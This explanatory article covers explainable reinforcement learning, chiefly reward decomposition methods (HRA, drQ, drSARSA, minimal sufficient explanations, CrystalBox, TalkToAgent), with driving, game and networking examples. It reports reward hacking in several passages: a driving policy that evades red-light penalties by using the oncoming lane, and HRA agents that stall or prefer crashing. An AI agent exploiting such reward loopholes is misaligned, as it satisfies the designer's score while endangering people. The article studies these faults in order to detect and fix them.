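# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by their rewards, and the case for judging them by behaviour

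## Reinforcement learning policies and why people want to understand them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Most of the programs that beat people at board games and video games use it, and researchers have applied it to drone racing, driving, traffic lights and the training of language models. In most of these systems a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network why it picked one over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. One family of methods, utility-based explanations, draws on the score. These methods explain an action by the rewards that the agent expects to follow, or a whole course of behaviour by the goal that the agent seems to pursue. They compete with simpler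 ways of understanding an agent.

### The basic concepts in one example

A self-driving car approaches a red light, and its destination is just past the junction. The *state* is the information the agent acts on, such as the car's speed, the colour of the light and the positions of other vehicles. The agent's possible *actions* are to brake, drive on, or swing into the empty oncoming lane and pass the light there. After each action, the car enters a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers, and here the designer has chosen +10 for reaching the destination, −8 for crossing the stop line on red, and 0 for everything else. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour collects the largest total reward. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

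Designers usually make distant rewards count for less than near ones. They do this with a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points for arriving are worth 9 after one step, 8.1 after two and 7.29 after three. The *Q-value* of an action adds up the discounted rewards that should follow it:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

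Here the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. The r terms are the rewards at successive steps, and E stands for the average over whatever chance may bring. For the car at the light, the sums might look like this:

| First action | Rewards, step by step | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and wait for green | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 7.29 |
| Drive through on red | −8, 10 | 1 |
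| Pass the light in the oncoming lane | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 |

Braking is worth more than driving through. If the designer had set the penalty at −1, driving through would be worth 8 and the car would run the light. The third action is worth more than either, because the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction and a car in the other lane never crosses it.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in a simulator that drew each red light as a line across the entering lane. One policy exploited this loophole by learning to drive around the line on the oncoming side of the road.

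How does an agent come by its Q-values? In Q-learning, a standard method, it starts with guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, and α sets how far the estimate moves. In many newer systems, including the Tartu policies, the network outputs a choice of action directly, and a second output estimates the future reward from the current state. Such an agent may have no Q-values for the actions it rejected, so it may not be possible to explain its choice by comparing them.

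### Why a neural network policy is opaque

In a toy world, the agent could keep its Q-values in a table and a person could look them up. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that realistic tasks have far too many states for that, so engineers use a neural network to approximate the table or the policy. The Tartu networks take in the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the positions of 200 pieces of road and a description of the car itself, and return a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second. They have 596,000 and 638,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Gigaflow, the larger system that Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce, has about 6 million. Anyone with the files can print out all of these numbers, but the printout would not show why the car swung into the oncoming lane, because no single parameter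 stands for "red light" or "wrong side of the road" and the behaviour comes from all of them together.

The reward function is short and easy to read by comparison. Tartu's has eight terms: a reward for each waypoint, penalties for hitting a vehicle, hitting the road edge, crossing a red line and accelerating harshly, and small rewards for keeping to the lane centre, pointing along the road and staying in motion. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a similar weighted sum, with terms for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. Much of the appeal of utility-based explanation comes from this contrast, since the reward is the one part of the system that a person wrote down, in terms that other people use.

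However, knowing what these agents are optimizing for requires knowing the weights on the reward terms as well as the terms themselves. Both projects vary the weights at random from car to car during training and feed them to the network as an extra input, so a single network can produce a cautious driver or one that largely ignores collisions.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

An explanation that helps one person may not help another. For example, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an explanation made for a researcher tracing a fault will not help an ordinary user decide how much to trust the system.

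Developers have the best-documented need, which is to find mistakes in the reward function or in the training. Such mistakes are common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used published reward functions for self-driving cars to score two journeys: one in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. The group then worked out how often a car could crash before each function would rate staying parked above driving. Even the strictest of the nine would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The exercise needed only arithmetic on the reward functions, with no trained agent. These functions date from 2021 or earlier,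 and designers may have improved since.

The Tartu team found faults in its own work by watching recordings of 110 red-light violations by one policy in the CARLA driving simulator. About 84% came from a mismatch between CARLA's rule for red lights and the rule used in training. In the other 16%, the policy used the trick with the oncoming lane. Here too nobody used an explanation method, which is relevant to the argument for building one to meet developers' needs.

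Operators, the people who supervise an agent at work, need to know when to trust it and when to step in. In a case study in *SPOTting the Future* (2026), an agent recommends phases for the traffic signals at a simulated junction, and a human operator must follow or override each recommendation. Mehmeti (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, gives lack of transparency as a reason why reinforcement learning has found limited use in air traffic control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in power-grid control rooms as still in its infancy and recommends introducing it step by step so that operators can learn and build trust. The case for explaining agents to operators therefore rests largely on simulations and plans.

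The worry is sound, though. In the tests of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), driving policies trained among copies of themselves almost never caused a collision when the other cars were also copies, but did worse among cars that followed a simple rule-based driving model. An operator who had seen only the first result would trust the policy too much.

People who work beside an agent mostly want to predict it. Evidence for this comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may exchange only a few hints. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory paired people with a learned agent and with a hand-written, rule-based one, teams scored no better with the learned agent, and players found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team did well. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models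 of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, with 241 players and a wider range of agents. The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated their partner (0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that moved at random). Moves that looked irrational mattered a lot to players. They could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the clicks that followed a played card were about cards the agent could have known were unplayable.

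In the second study, some learned agents received higher ratings than the rule-based ones without any explanations. This suggests that changing how an agent is trained can make it a more predictable teammate, as can explaining its choices better. The same problem has higher stakes in self-driving, where *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

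Auditors and regulators want grounds for approving or refusing a system. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes their interest as accountability in systems that affect the public. The documented example, however, concerns behaviour. Knox and colleagues reported in 2021 that California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and the miles driven per "disengagement", meaning each time the automatic mode switched off or a safety driver took over. Critics objected that miles per disengagement doesn't account for how hard the driving was. It also depends on the safety driver, since a nervous one lowers the figure while perhaps preventing crashes. These requirements did not include explaining why the car did what it did. The call for explanations on regulators'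 behalf seems to come mostly from researchers who expect regulators to want them.

### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain than a classification

Most techniques for explaining neural networks were developed for classifiers, which assign a label to an input. If a classifier marks an X-ray as showing a fracture, the explanation has one input and one output to connect, and a doctor can check the label against the image. People often cannot check an agent's action this way. In the driving example, braking and swerving into the oncoming lane both earn no reward at the first step, and they differ only in what happens two and three steps later.

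Real tasks involve longer delays between actions and their results. A training episode for the Tartu policies lasts 20 to 40 seconds, or 200 to 400 actions at ten decisions a second, and on a real journey much of what makes the drive good or bad becomes clear only at the end. A Q-value also depends on the agent continuing to follow its policy. Braking at the light is worthwhile only if the car also moves away when the light turns green, so explaining one action partly means predicting later ones.

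In AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, observers took the program's 37th move in one game for a mistake and later recognised it as the move that won. Siu and colleagues use this example to show how a sound long-term choice can look wrong to a partner who sees only a few moves ahead. The traffic-signal study raises a similar problem with explanation tools. It argues that SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a single output, misses warning signs that appear when an explanation covers future events.

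Gyevnar and Towers doubt that explaining every action separately would help much, since a person would have to read hundreds of explanations and might still not understand the agent's plan. Yet Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted only 13 works that explain a sequence of actions, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a policy as a whole. Saulières suspects that methods made for classifiers influenced this distribution.

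### Three responses to an opaque policy

The first response keeps the neural network and explains it by its rewards. In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into named parts so that the agent can learn a separate Q-value for each. The car's choice to brake can then be broken down into points for progress and points for obeying the light. When nobody knows the reward function, researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer one from the agent's behaviour.

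A second response is to use a readable policy instead of an opaque one. Engineers can train a readable policy from the start, such as a small decision tree or a set of if-then rules, or they can train a network first and then fit a readable policy to its choices, as the 2018 method VIPER does with decision trees. If the tree then drives the car, reading it means reading the actual policy. If the network still drives and the tree is only used to explain its choices, the tree is an approximation that may be wrong in situations missing from the examples it learned from.

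The remaining response is to leave the network closed and judge the agent by its behaviour alone, through tests, recordings and accident figures.

Saliency maps, which are pictures marking the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, belong to none of these. One common method blurs a patch of the image, records how much the agent's choice changes, and repeats this across the image. The map shows what the network responds to but not what the agent stands to gain. Milani and colleagues consider these maps insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective.

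A method can require access to an agent's internal estimates even if it shows people only the agent's behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, a well-known method for summarising policies, shows only short video clips of the agent in action. However, it chooses those clips by finding the states with the widest gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values, so someone who can only watch the agent could not run it.

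| Method | Access it needs | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | A reward function split up before training, with Q-values for each part | Expected reward from each part, for each action |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Records of behaviour | A reward function that would account for the behaviour |
| Decision tree fitted by VIPER | The trained policy and its Q-values | A chain of if-then tests |
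| Saliency map | The network, or its outputs for altered inputs | A picture with the influential parts marked |
| HIGHLIGHTS summary | Q-values and recordings | Short clips of behaviour |
| Road-test statistics | Records of behaviour | Figures such as miles per collision |

These requirements determine who can use each method. A developer can split up the reward before training begins, but an auditor who can reach the finished system only through a company's interface usually cannot. Rachum and colleagues note that having only this outside access would rule out several of the main methods, including decision-tree extraction and, on their account, saliency maps. Saliency maps made by blurring may be an exception, since they require only submitting altered images and reading the response.

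### Two tests: faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of what determines the agent's actions. It is easy to overlook because a false explanation can sound reasonable. Some systems learn to produce plain-English explanations from examples of people giving reasons for actions. Milani and colleagues caution that these explanations may reflect how a human would think about the task and may increase trust without justification. Matching the agent's behaviour is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because two quite different mechanisms can produce the same actions in every situation tested.

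A reward function specifies what a policy was trained to do, but the policy may have learned something else. The Tartu policies received no reward for halting at stop signs, and Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 occasions in CARLA when a policy failed to halt properly at one. In 62% of them there was no other vehicle to give way to, and the reward function explains these failures well. In another 14% the car drove on and created a dangerous situation. The reward function is a poor explanation for these, because it penalised collisions and the team had set that penalty to the highest value used in training.

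An explanation is useful if it helps a person do something, such as predict what the agent will do, decide when to overrule it or find a fault. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers too often judge usefulness by asking people whether they feel they understand, which measures opinion. They prefer tasks with right answers. In next-action prediction, a person sees a situation and must say what the agent will do. In goal identification, researchers train several agents on different reward functions, and people must work out which goal a given agent was trained to pursue. Saulières surveyed 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning and found a user study of any kind in only 55.

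An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. The full list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful, but a person can learn almost nothing from it. The rule "the car stops at red lights" is easy to remember. For the car in the driving example, it would predict correctly at every junction where traffic fills the oncoming lane, but fail at the first junction where that lane was empty.

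## Splitting expected reward into named parts

In the driving example, passing the light in the oncoming lane has a Q-value of 8.1 and braking has a Q-value of 7.29. These totals show which action the agent prefers but not why, because each one combines the reward for arriving with the penalty for crossing the line on red. Reward decomposition tracks the two separately, so a person can see which one led to a choice.

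### A reward with several entries

After each action, the agent receives a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single number. The list has one entry, or component, for each kind of reward. For the car, the components could be progress and red lights, so that arriving earns (10, 0) and crossing the line on red earns (0, −8). The overall reward is the sum of the component rewards:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

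The agent still aims for the largest total. However, it now learns a separate Q-value for each component, written Q_c, which is the discounted reward of that kind alone that should follow an action. For the car at the light, the Q-values split like this:

| First action | Progress | Red lights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and wait for green | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Drive through on red | 9 | −8 | 1 |
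| Pass the light in the oncoming lane | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

The last row gives a designer a clue to the loophole, because the car's expected red-light penalty is zero even though it is about to get past a red light.

The components always add up to the ordinary Q-value, because it makes no difference whether one adds up the components first or the time steps first:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_c r_c,t] = Σ_c E[Σ_t γ^t r_c,t] = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

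This is true of any policy, good or bad, as long as every component uses the same discount factor and describes the same policy. Some training methods produce components that describe different policies, and those components make poor explanations.

Designers often write each component as a measured quantity multiplied by a weight. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) keeps the two separate when valuing footballers' actions. Its model estimates how much of each tactical quantity will build up after an action, and a list of weights converts those amounts into a value. The estimates describe how the players in the data played. Retraining a reinforcement learning agent with new weights, however, usually produces a new policy, so the old components would no longer describe it.

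### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers split rewards into parts long before they used the parts to explain anything. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) built a complex agent out of simpler ones. Each simple agent had its own reward function, learned its own Q-values and passed them to a central arbitrator, which chose the action with the highest total Q-value. In some tasks, this let each simple agent ignore much of the state. The combined agent reached the best overall policy if the simple agents all learned by SARSA, but not if they all ran Q-learning on their own rewards.

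In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split the reward into parts to make learning faster. Their system, HRA, learns a separate set of Q-values for each part and chooses actions by the sum of those values. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward function. HRA scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. The group didn't use the separate values to explain moves. They also accepted from the outset that the learned values would generally lead to a good policy rather than the best one.

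Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) extended reward decomposition to explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They worked on programs in which the programmer leaves some decisions open for reinforcement learning to fill in, and they let the programmer label each reward. In their test world, an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random. There are nine labels, one for the lightning and one for each of the eight fruit locations. Labelling takes the programmer little effort, since writing a reward function already involves thinking about the different ways to earn or lose points.

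In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues including Erwig and Fern then examined whether the learned components were correct. They compared three rules for learning the components and found that only one was satisfactory in theory.

### Three rules for learning the components

All three rules correct each component after every step, in the same way as ordinary Q-learning:

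Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α(r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a))

They differ only in a′, the action the update assumes the agent will take in the next state. Suppose that in the next state the agent can take gold worth 10 or treasure worth 15, but not both. An agent that maximises its total reward will take the treasure.

HRA updates each component using the action that is best for that component alone. The gold component therefore learns 10 and the treasure component learns 15. These add up to a value of 25 points for the next state, which no policy could collect.

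Decomposed-reward Q-learning, or drQ, finds the action with the highest total value and then updates every component using that action. The gold component learns 0 and the treasure component learns 15, which is what the agent will receive.

The third rule, drSARSA, applies the method of Russell and Zimdars to kinds of reward instead of simple agents. It uses the action the agent actually takes next during training, which is sometimes random because the agent is exploring. If the agent takes the gold one time in ten, the components settle at 1 for gold and 13.5 for treasure. Engineers usually switch exploration off after training, so the finished agent always takes the treasure, but its components still include a little gold. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because the agent would then rarely try the actions it rejects, and an explanation needs accurate values for those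 too.

| Rule | Action assumed in the next state | What each component converges to | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best one for that component | Value of pursuing that component alone | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| drSARSA | The one taken in training | Value under the exploring policy | 1 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| drQ | The best one for the total | Value under the best overall policy | 0 | 15 | 15 |

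Juozapaitis and colleagues took the drQ update from earlier work on teams of agents and proved that every component converges to its correct value under the best policy. Roughly, once the totals are accurate enough, the preferred action in each state stops changing, and the agent is then only estimating each component's value for a fixed policy. The proof assumes that the agent stores its Q-values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. It does not cover neural networks, so a network's components need to be tested for accuracy.

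*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed how HRA's inflated totals can also ruin the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent choosing between the gold and the treasure may also wait. Waiting earns nothing but leaves both prizes available, so HRA values it at 25γ, or 22.5 if γ is 0.9. Taking the treasure is worth only 15, so the agent waits, faces the same choice again, and waits forever. This happens whenever γ is above 0.6.

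Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in a simplified Pac-Man game. With γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this, and the agent played almost optimally. But it also became short-sighted, and it played worse when the researchers added a little noise to the rewards.

The high scores in Ms. Pac-Man came from a different version of HRA, in which van Seijen and colleagues had each component estimate the reward that would follow if the player moved at random from then on. These estimates add up correctly because they all describe the same policy, but the agent doesn't follow that policy when it plays. An explanation built on them would justify a skilled player's move by the reward a random player would go on to earn. The approach also exaggerates danger. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent judging a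 bridge by what would happen to someone stepping at random would refuse to cross it.

### The test in CliffWorld

To measure how wrong the components can be, Juozapaitis and colleagues used CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true Q-values. The agent can pick up gold bars worth 10 and must avoid cliffs and a monster. One treasure is worth 1 and another 15, and reaching either ends the episode. The researchers trained neural-network versions of the three rules. At intervals, they calculated the true component Q-values for each agent's current policy and compared them with the learned ones.

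For drQ and drSARSA, the average error fell almost to zero and both agents learned the best policy, so drSARSA's theoretical flaw made little practical difference in this world. HRA's errors stayed large and its agent failed. When it reached the cell directly below the better treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The component Q-values showed that HRA predicted both the treasure and some gold for every action except the one that took the treasure. This was the same double counting as in the example of gold and treasure, and the total Q-values alone would not have shown where the extra points came from.

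HRA's components are wrong as forecasts, since the agent never collects the gold. But they do determine what the agent does, because it picks the action with the highest sum of components, so the team could use them to work out why the agent was stuck. They are informative when read as the agent's own mistaken estimates, but misleading when read as predictions of what will happen. With drQ, the two readings agree if training has gone well.

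*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a later study that tested reward explanations on people, trained its agents with HRA despite the warning about it. The study checked that splitting the reward did not harm learning in its highway-driving task, but an agent can drive well and still have inaccurate components.

### Comparing two actions

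To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Erwig and colleagues subtract the components of one from those of the other. They call the result a *reward difference explanation*, or RDX:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive number is a reason to choose a₁, and a negative number is a reason to choose a₂. For the car at the red light, comparing the oncoming lane with braking gives +0.81 for progress and 0 for red lights. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, with one component for the gopher and another for the ground. On the gopher component, moving left scored 0.396 more than moving left and firing, while on the ground component it scored 0.047 less. The gopher component therefore accounts for the choice to move left without firing.

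With ten or more components, an RDX can be too much to take in. The *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX, picks out the few that settle the matter. Suppose a self-driving car joins a motorway by accelerating into a gap instead of slowing down to wait for the next one, and the differences in favour of accelerating are:

| Component | Difference |
|---|---|
| Progress | +6 |
| Collision avoidance | +4 |
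| Smoothness | +1 |
| Fuel | −6.5 |
| Lane-keeping | −0.5 |

The total disadvantage of accelerating is 6.5 + 0.5 = 7. To find the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs this, the calculation adds them up, largest first, until the total exceeds 7. Progress alone gives 6, which is too little. Progress and collision avoidance together give 10, so these two are the critical positive reasons, and the set doesn't include smoothness.

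Juozapaitis and colleagues added a set of critical negative reasons to explain why both positive reasons were needed. Without the smaller positive reason, the advantage would be 10 − 4 = 6. The critical negative reasons are the smallest set of drawbacks that adds up to more than this remaining advantage. Here, fuel is enough by itself, at 6.5. The full explanation is that the car accelerated for progress and collision avoidance, and that progress alone would not have justified the fuel.

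If one action is better on every component, there is no disadvantage to overcome, so both sets are empty. In other cases, all the components may be necessary, and the MSX is no shorter than the RDX. In the fruit-collecting world, explanations were usually very short, and one reward type was enough in the vast majority of comparisons. For example, when Erwig and colleagues compared moving right with moving left in one state, a single fruit contributed 0.14, which outweighed combined losses of about 0.12.

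An MSX depends on how the designer divided the reward, and van Seijen and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to divide it. Suppose the designer of the motorway car had split collision avoidance into collisions with cars and collisions with lorries, each worth +2. Progress and either one would then add up to 8, enough to outweigh the disadvantage of 7. The method breaks such ties alphabetically, so the explanation would include cars and leave out lorries. The agent's decision and its total Q-values would not change. Readers of an MSX therefore need to know what the components are and that a missing one may still matter.

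### The earlier version by Khan, Poupart and Black

The idea of a smallest sufficient explanation goes back to *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009). The programs it explained calculated the best action from a complete model of the task, rather than learning by trial and error. One advised students at the University of Waterloo on which courses to take. Another gave people with dementia prompts to help them wash their hands, and its explanations were for the carers.

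Each item in these explanations gives an outcome, such as finishing the required courses by the final term, and how often the plan should lead to it. The item's contribution to the expected reward is that frequency multiplied by the outcome's reward. The program adds items, starting with those that contribute most, until the list is enough to prove that the recommended action beats every alternative, even if every outcome left out has the worst possible reward. The handwashing task had 19 possible items, and no explanation in 382 randomly generated situations needed more than six.

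The later MSX requires less proof because it compares only two actions and uses the agent's own estimates of the drawbacks instead of assuming the worst. This makes explanations shorter, but a person who wants to know why an action beat five others needs five separate explanations.

For large tasks, Khan and colleagues (2009) added up separate reward variables, such as one for each degree requirement, and built their explanations from them. Both later papers therefore go too far in describing the 2009 work as not using reward decomposition. The later work added a way to learn the components without a model of the task.

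Khan and colleagues also showed their course advice to 37 students. The students kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, which is the kind of question an RDX answers, and the researchers extended the program to answer it. Students at first disagreed with the advice in 26 of 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of these. In most of the other cases, the students cared about something the program did not consider, such as their interests or career plans, so no explanation in terms of its rewards could have settled the disagreement.

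### What the components revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues also tried their tools on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a main engine, a left engine, a right engine or none. Landing safely earns 100 points, crashing loses 100, and burning fuel loses a small amount. The standard version also includes *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide an agent while it learns. The team split these into four components: the craft's angle, its legs' contact with the ground, its distance from the landing pad, and its speed. Agents trained with drQ and drSARSA learned to land consistently.

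The MSX for firing the main engine near the ground consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad, and the same was true at most other decisions. The researchers had expected avoiding a crash to matter most near the ground. They considered the result important because a designer ultimately wants a safe landing.

The finding may be less worrying than it sounds, because an RDX shows only how two actions differ. If the agent expects to land safely whichever engine it fires next, the crash component will mostly cancel out, however large the penalty is. Some shaping rewards are also designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Finding out whether the shaping rewards had distorted this agent's behaviour would have required looking at how it lands, or retraining it without them.

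The HRA agent's policy got steadily worse until the agent preferred to crash. In one state shortly before a crash, the RDX showed that the agent chose to fire no engine in order to avoid the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Each component was optimised for its own penalty, and ending the flight quickly reduced most of these penalties.

The strongest result was the discovery of a fault in the training. Some of HRA's components had large positive values even though they covered only penalties, and negative rewards cannot add up to a positive number. The team traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters. Early in training, Adam could push these values slightly above zero, and later updates built on the error and made it larger. A person looking only at total Q-values, which can be positive or negative, would probably have missed this. Checking the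 sign of a penalty component also requires no judgement about whether an explanation sounds plausible.

In these case studies, researchers examined their own agents in two small worlds. The studies show that an expert can find faults this way, but not how often other people would. In a separate study, Anderson and colleagues tested the explanations on people with no training in AI.

### What the method requires

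The designer must know the reward function and be able to split it into parts that mean something to people. This is often easy. The reward for OpenAI's agent in the video game Dota 2, for example, was a sum of more than ten quantities such as kills, deaths and net worth. But if the only reward in a game of Go is for winning, there is nothing to split. A designer could invent components such as territory and captured stones, but these would create a new reward function rather than explain the old one.

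In the original method, the reward also has to be split before learning starts, as Milani and colleagues point out, and the agent must learn Q-values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) extends the method to agents that choose actions directly. It adapts soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, to learn a separate estimate of future reward for each component. The adapted version performed about as well as standard soft actor-critic, and MacGlashan and colleagues used the estimates to find and fix problems in the design of agents and their environments.

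Even accurate components show only that a move is good for dealing with the gopher, not which features of the screen led the network to expect this. Lu and colleagues therefore combine the components with a search for a small set of factors in the state that is enough to account for the agent's rewards and actions. Saulières lists six works that pair reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. Milani and colleagues add that people need further help to turn this kind of explanation into something they can act on.

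### Adding forecasts to a finished controller

Retraining is a serious obstacle for companies that already have a working controller. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) avoids it by training a second network to forecast the controller's rewards. The paper tests this on two controllers from computer networking. One picks the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video, and is rewarded for high quality and penalised for stalling and for changes in quality. The other sets how fast a computer sends data, and its reward depends on throughput, delay and lost data.

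The method works in four steps:

1. Patel and colleagues run the finished controller in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions.
2. In some runs the controller makes every choice. In others the first action is an exploratory one and the controller takes over afterwards, which provides data on actions that it would normally reject.
3. For each state and action, they add up the discounted rewards that followed, separately for each component.
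4. They train the new network to predict these sums from the state and the action.

In one CrystalBox example, the controller picks medium quality at one moment in a video and high quality at another, though recent network conditions look much alike. LIME, a popular explanation tool that scores the influence of each input, listed much the same inputs for both choices. CrystalBox forecast that high quality would probably make the video stall at the first moment but would not at the second.

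Patel and colleagues tested the forecasts under network conditions kept out of training. CrystalBox had smaller errors on every component than two methods that estimate the rewards by running fresh simulations, both for actions the controller took and for ones it rejected. It made each forecast in less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough to warn an operator of trouble while the controller is running. The simulations took 50 to 250 milliseconds. CrystalBox also detected most long stalls with few false alarms, whereas the simulation methods missed all of them. The simulation methods detected more of the large changes in quality, but with more false alarms.

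The forecasts can also help set the weights in a reward function. In one test, a video controller kept lowering the quality when conditions seemed good. Its reward function put a weight of 100 on stalling, and the forecasts showed that the expected penalty for stalling was the reason for most of these drops. Controllers with a weight of 25 or 10 lowered the quality less often, and stalling was less often the reason.

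CrystalBox needs the reward function, a simulator and plenty of recorded conditions, but not access to how the controller was trained. It also relies on rewards that arrive at every step. Where rewards are rare, as in chess or a maze, the sums from individual runs vary so much that they would be hard for a network to learn from.

CrystalBox's forecasts can also be accurate without being faithful to how the controller decides. In a drQ agent, the components add up to the number that decides the action, whereas CrystalBox's forecasts play no part in the controller's decision. They can correctly predict that high quality would cause a stall even if the controller chose medium quality for some other reason, such as a quirk left over from training. Training the controller and the forecaster together may not bring them closer. When Patel and colleagues tried this on the data-sending task, giving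 the forecaster more weight made the controller worse without improving the forecasts.

### Having a language model write the split

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the remaining manual step, dividing the reward function into named parts. The system answers questions about a trained agent in plain English, using five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with different instructions. When someone asks what the agent is trying to achieve, one copy receives the Python code of the reward function and a description of the task. It rewrites the code to return each part separately and gives each part a short name. If the new code fails to run, another copy suggests how to fix it. The system then simulates what the agent would do next and plots each part of the reward over time.

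Kim and colleagues tested this on a standard process control problem, in which an agent runs two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. Water also flows through two upper tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other. The reward penalises the error in each tank and sudden changes to the pumps. The language model split this reward into three components, one for each tank and one for control effort. At one point in a test run, the plot showed a large penalty for the second tank that shrank quickly, followed by improvement in both tanks. From this, the system explained that the agent was correcting the second tank first and accepting some extra control effort to do so.

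This was an easy case, because the reward function was already a sum of three separate terms. Kim and colleagues report accuracy figures only for other parts of the system. For instance, GPT-4.1 matched about 97% of test questions to the right explanation tool, but this doesn't show how well it would divide a long and tangled reward function. A user could at least check the arithmetic by running the old and new code on the same states and comparing the totals, which would catch a missing term but wouldn't show whether a term's name was misleading.

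## Showing what rewards and events the agent expects, and when

Even when a Q-value covers only one kind of reward, it combines rewards that arrive at different times into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 now and a reward of about 16.9 in five steps have the same value. The agent receives the first as soon as it acts, but the second depends on five more steps going to plan. A person cannot tell from the Q-value which one the agent expects.

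Several methods fill this gap by forecasting what will follow an action. The forecast may come from the agent's own estimates, a separately trained predictor or a simulator, and the source matters most when the agent is wrong. If an agent driving a car is about to crash because it has underestimated its stopping distance, a simulator will show the crash, while the agent's own estimates will show the safe arrival that led it to keep driving.

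### Expected rewards, step by step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. Going up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and going down leads past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. Written out step by step, they look very different:

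| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

Their method, *temporal reward decomposition*, changes the agent's network so that it outputs a row like this for every action instead of a single Q-value:

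Q^TRD(s, a) = (E[r₀], E[γr₁], …, E[γ^(N−1) r_(N−1)], E[γ^N r_N + γ^(N+1) r_(N+1) + …])

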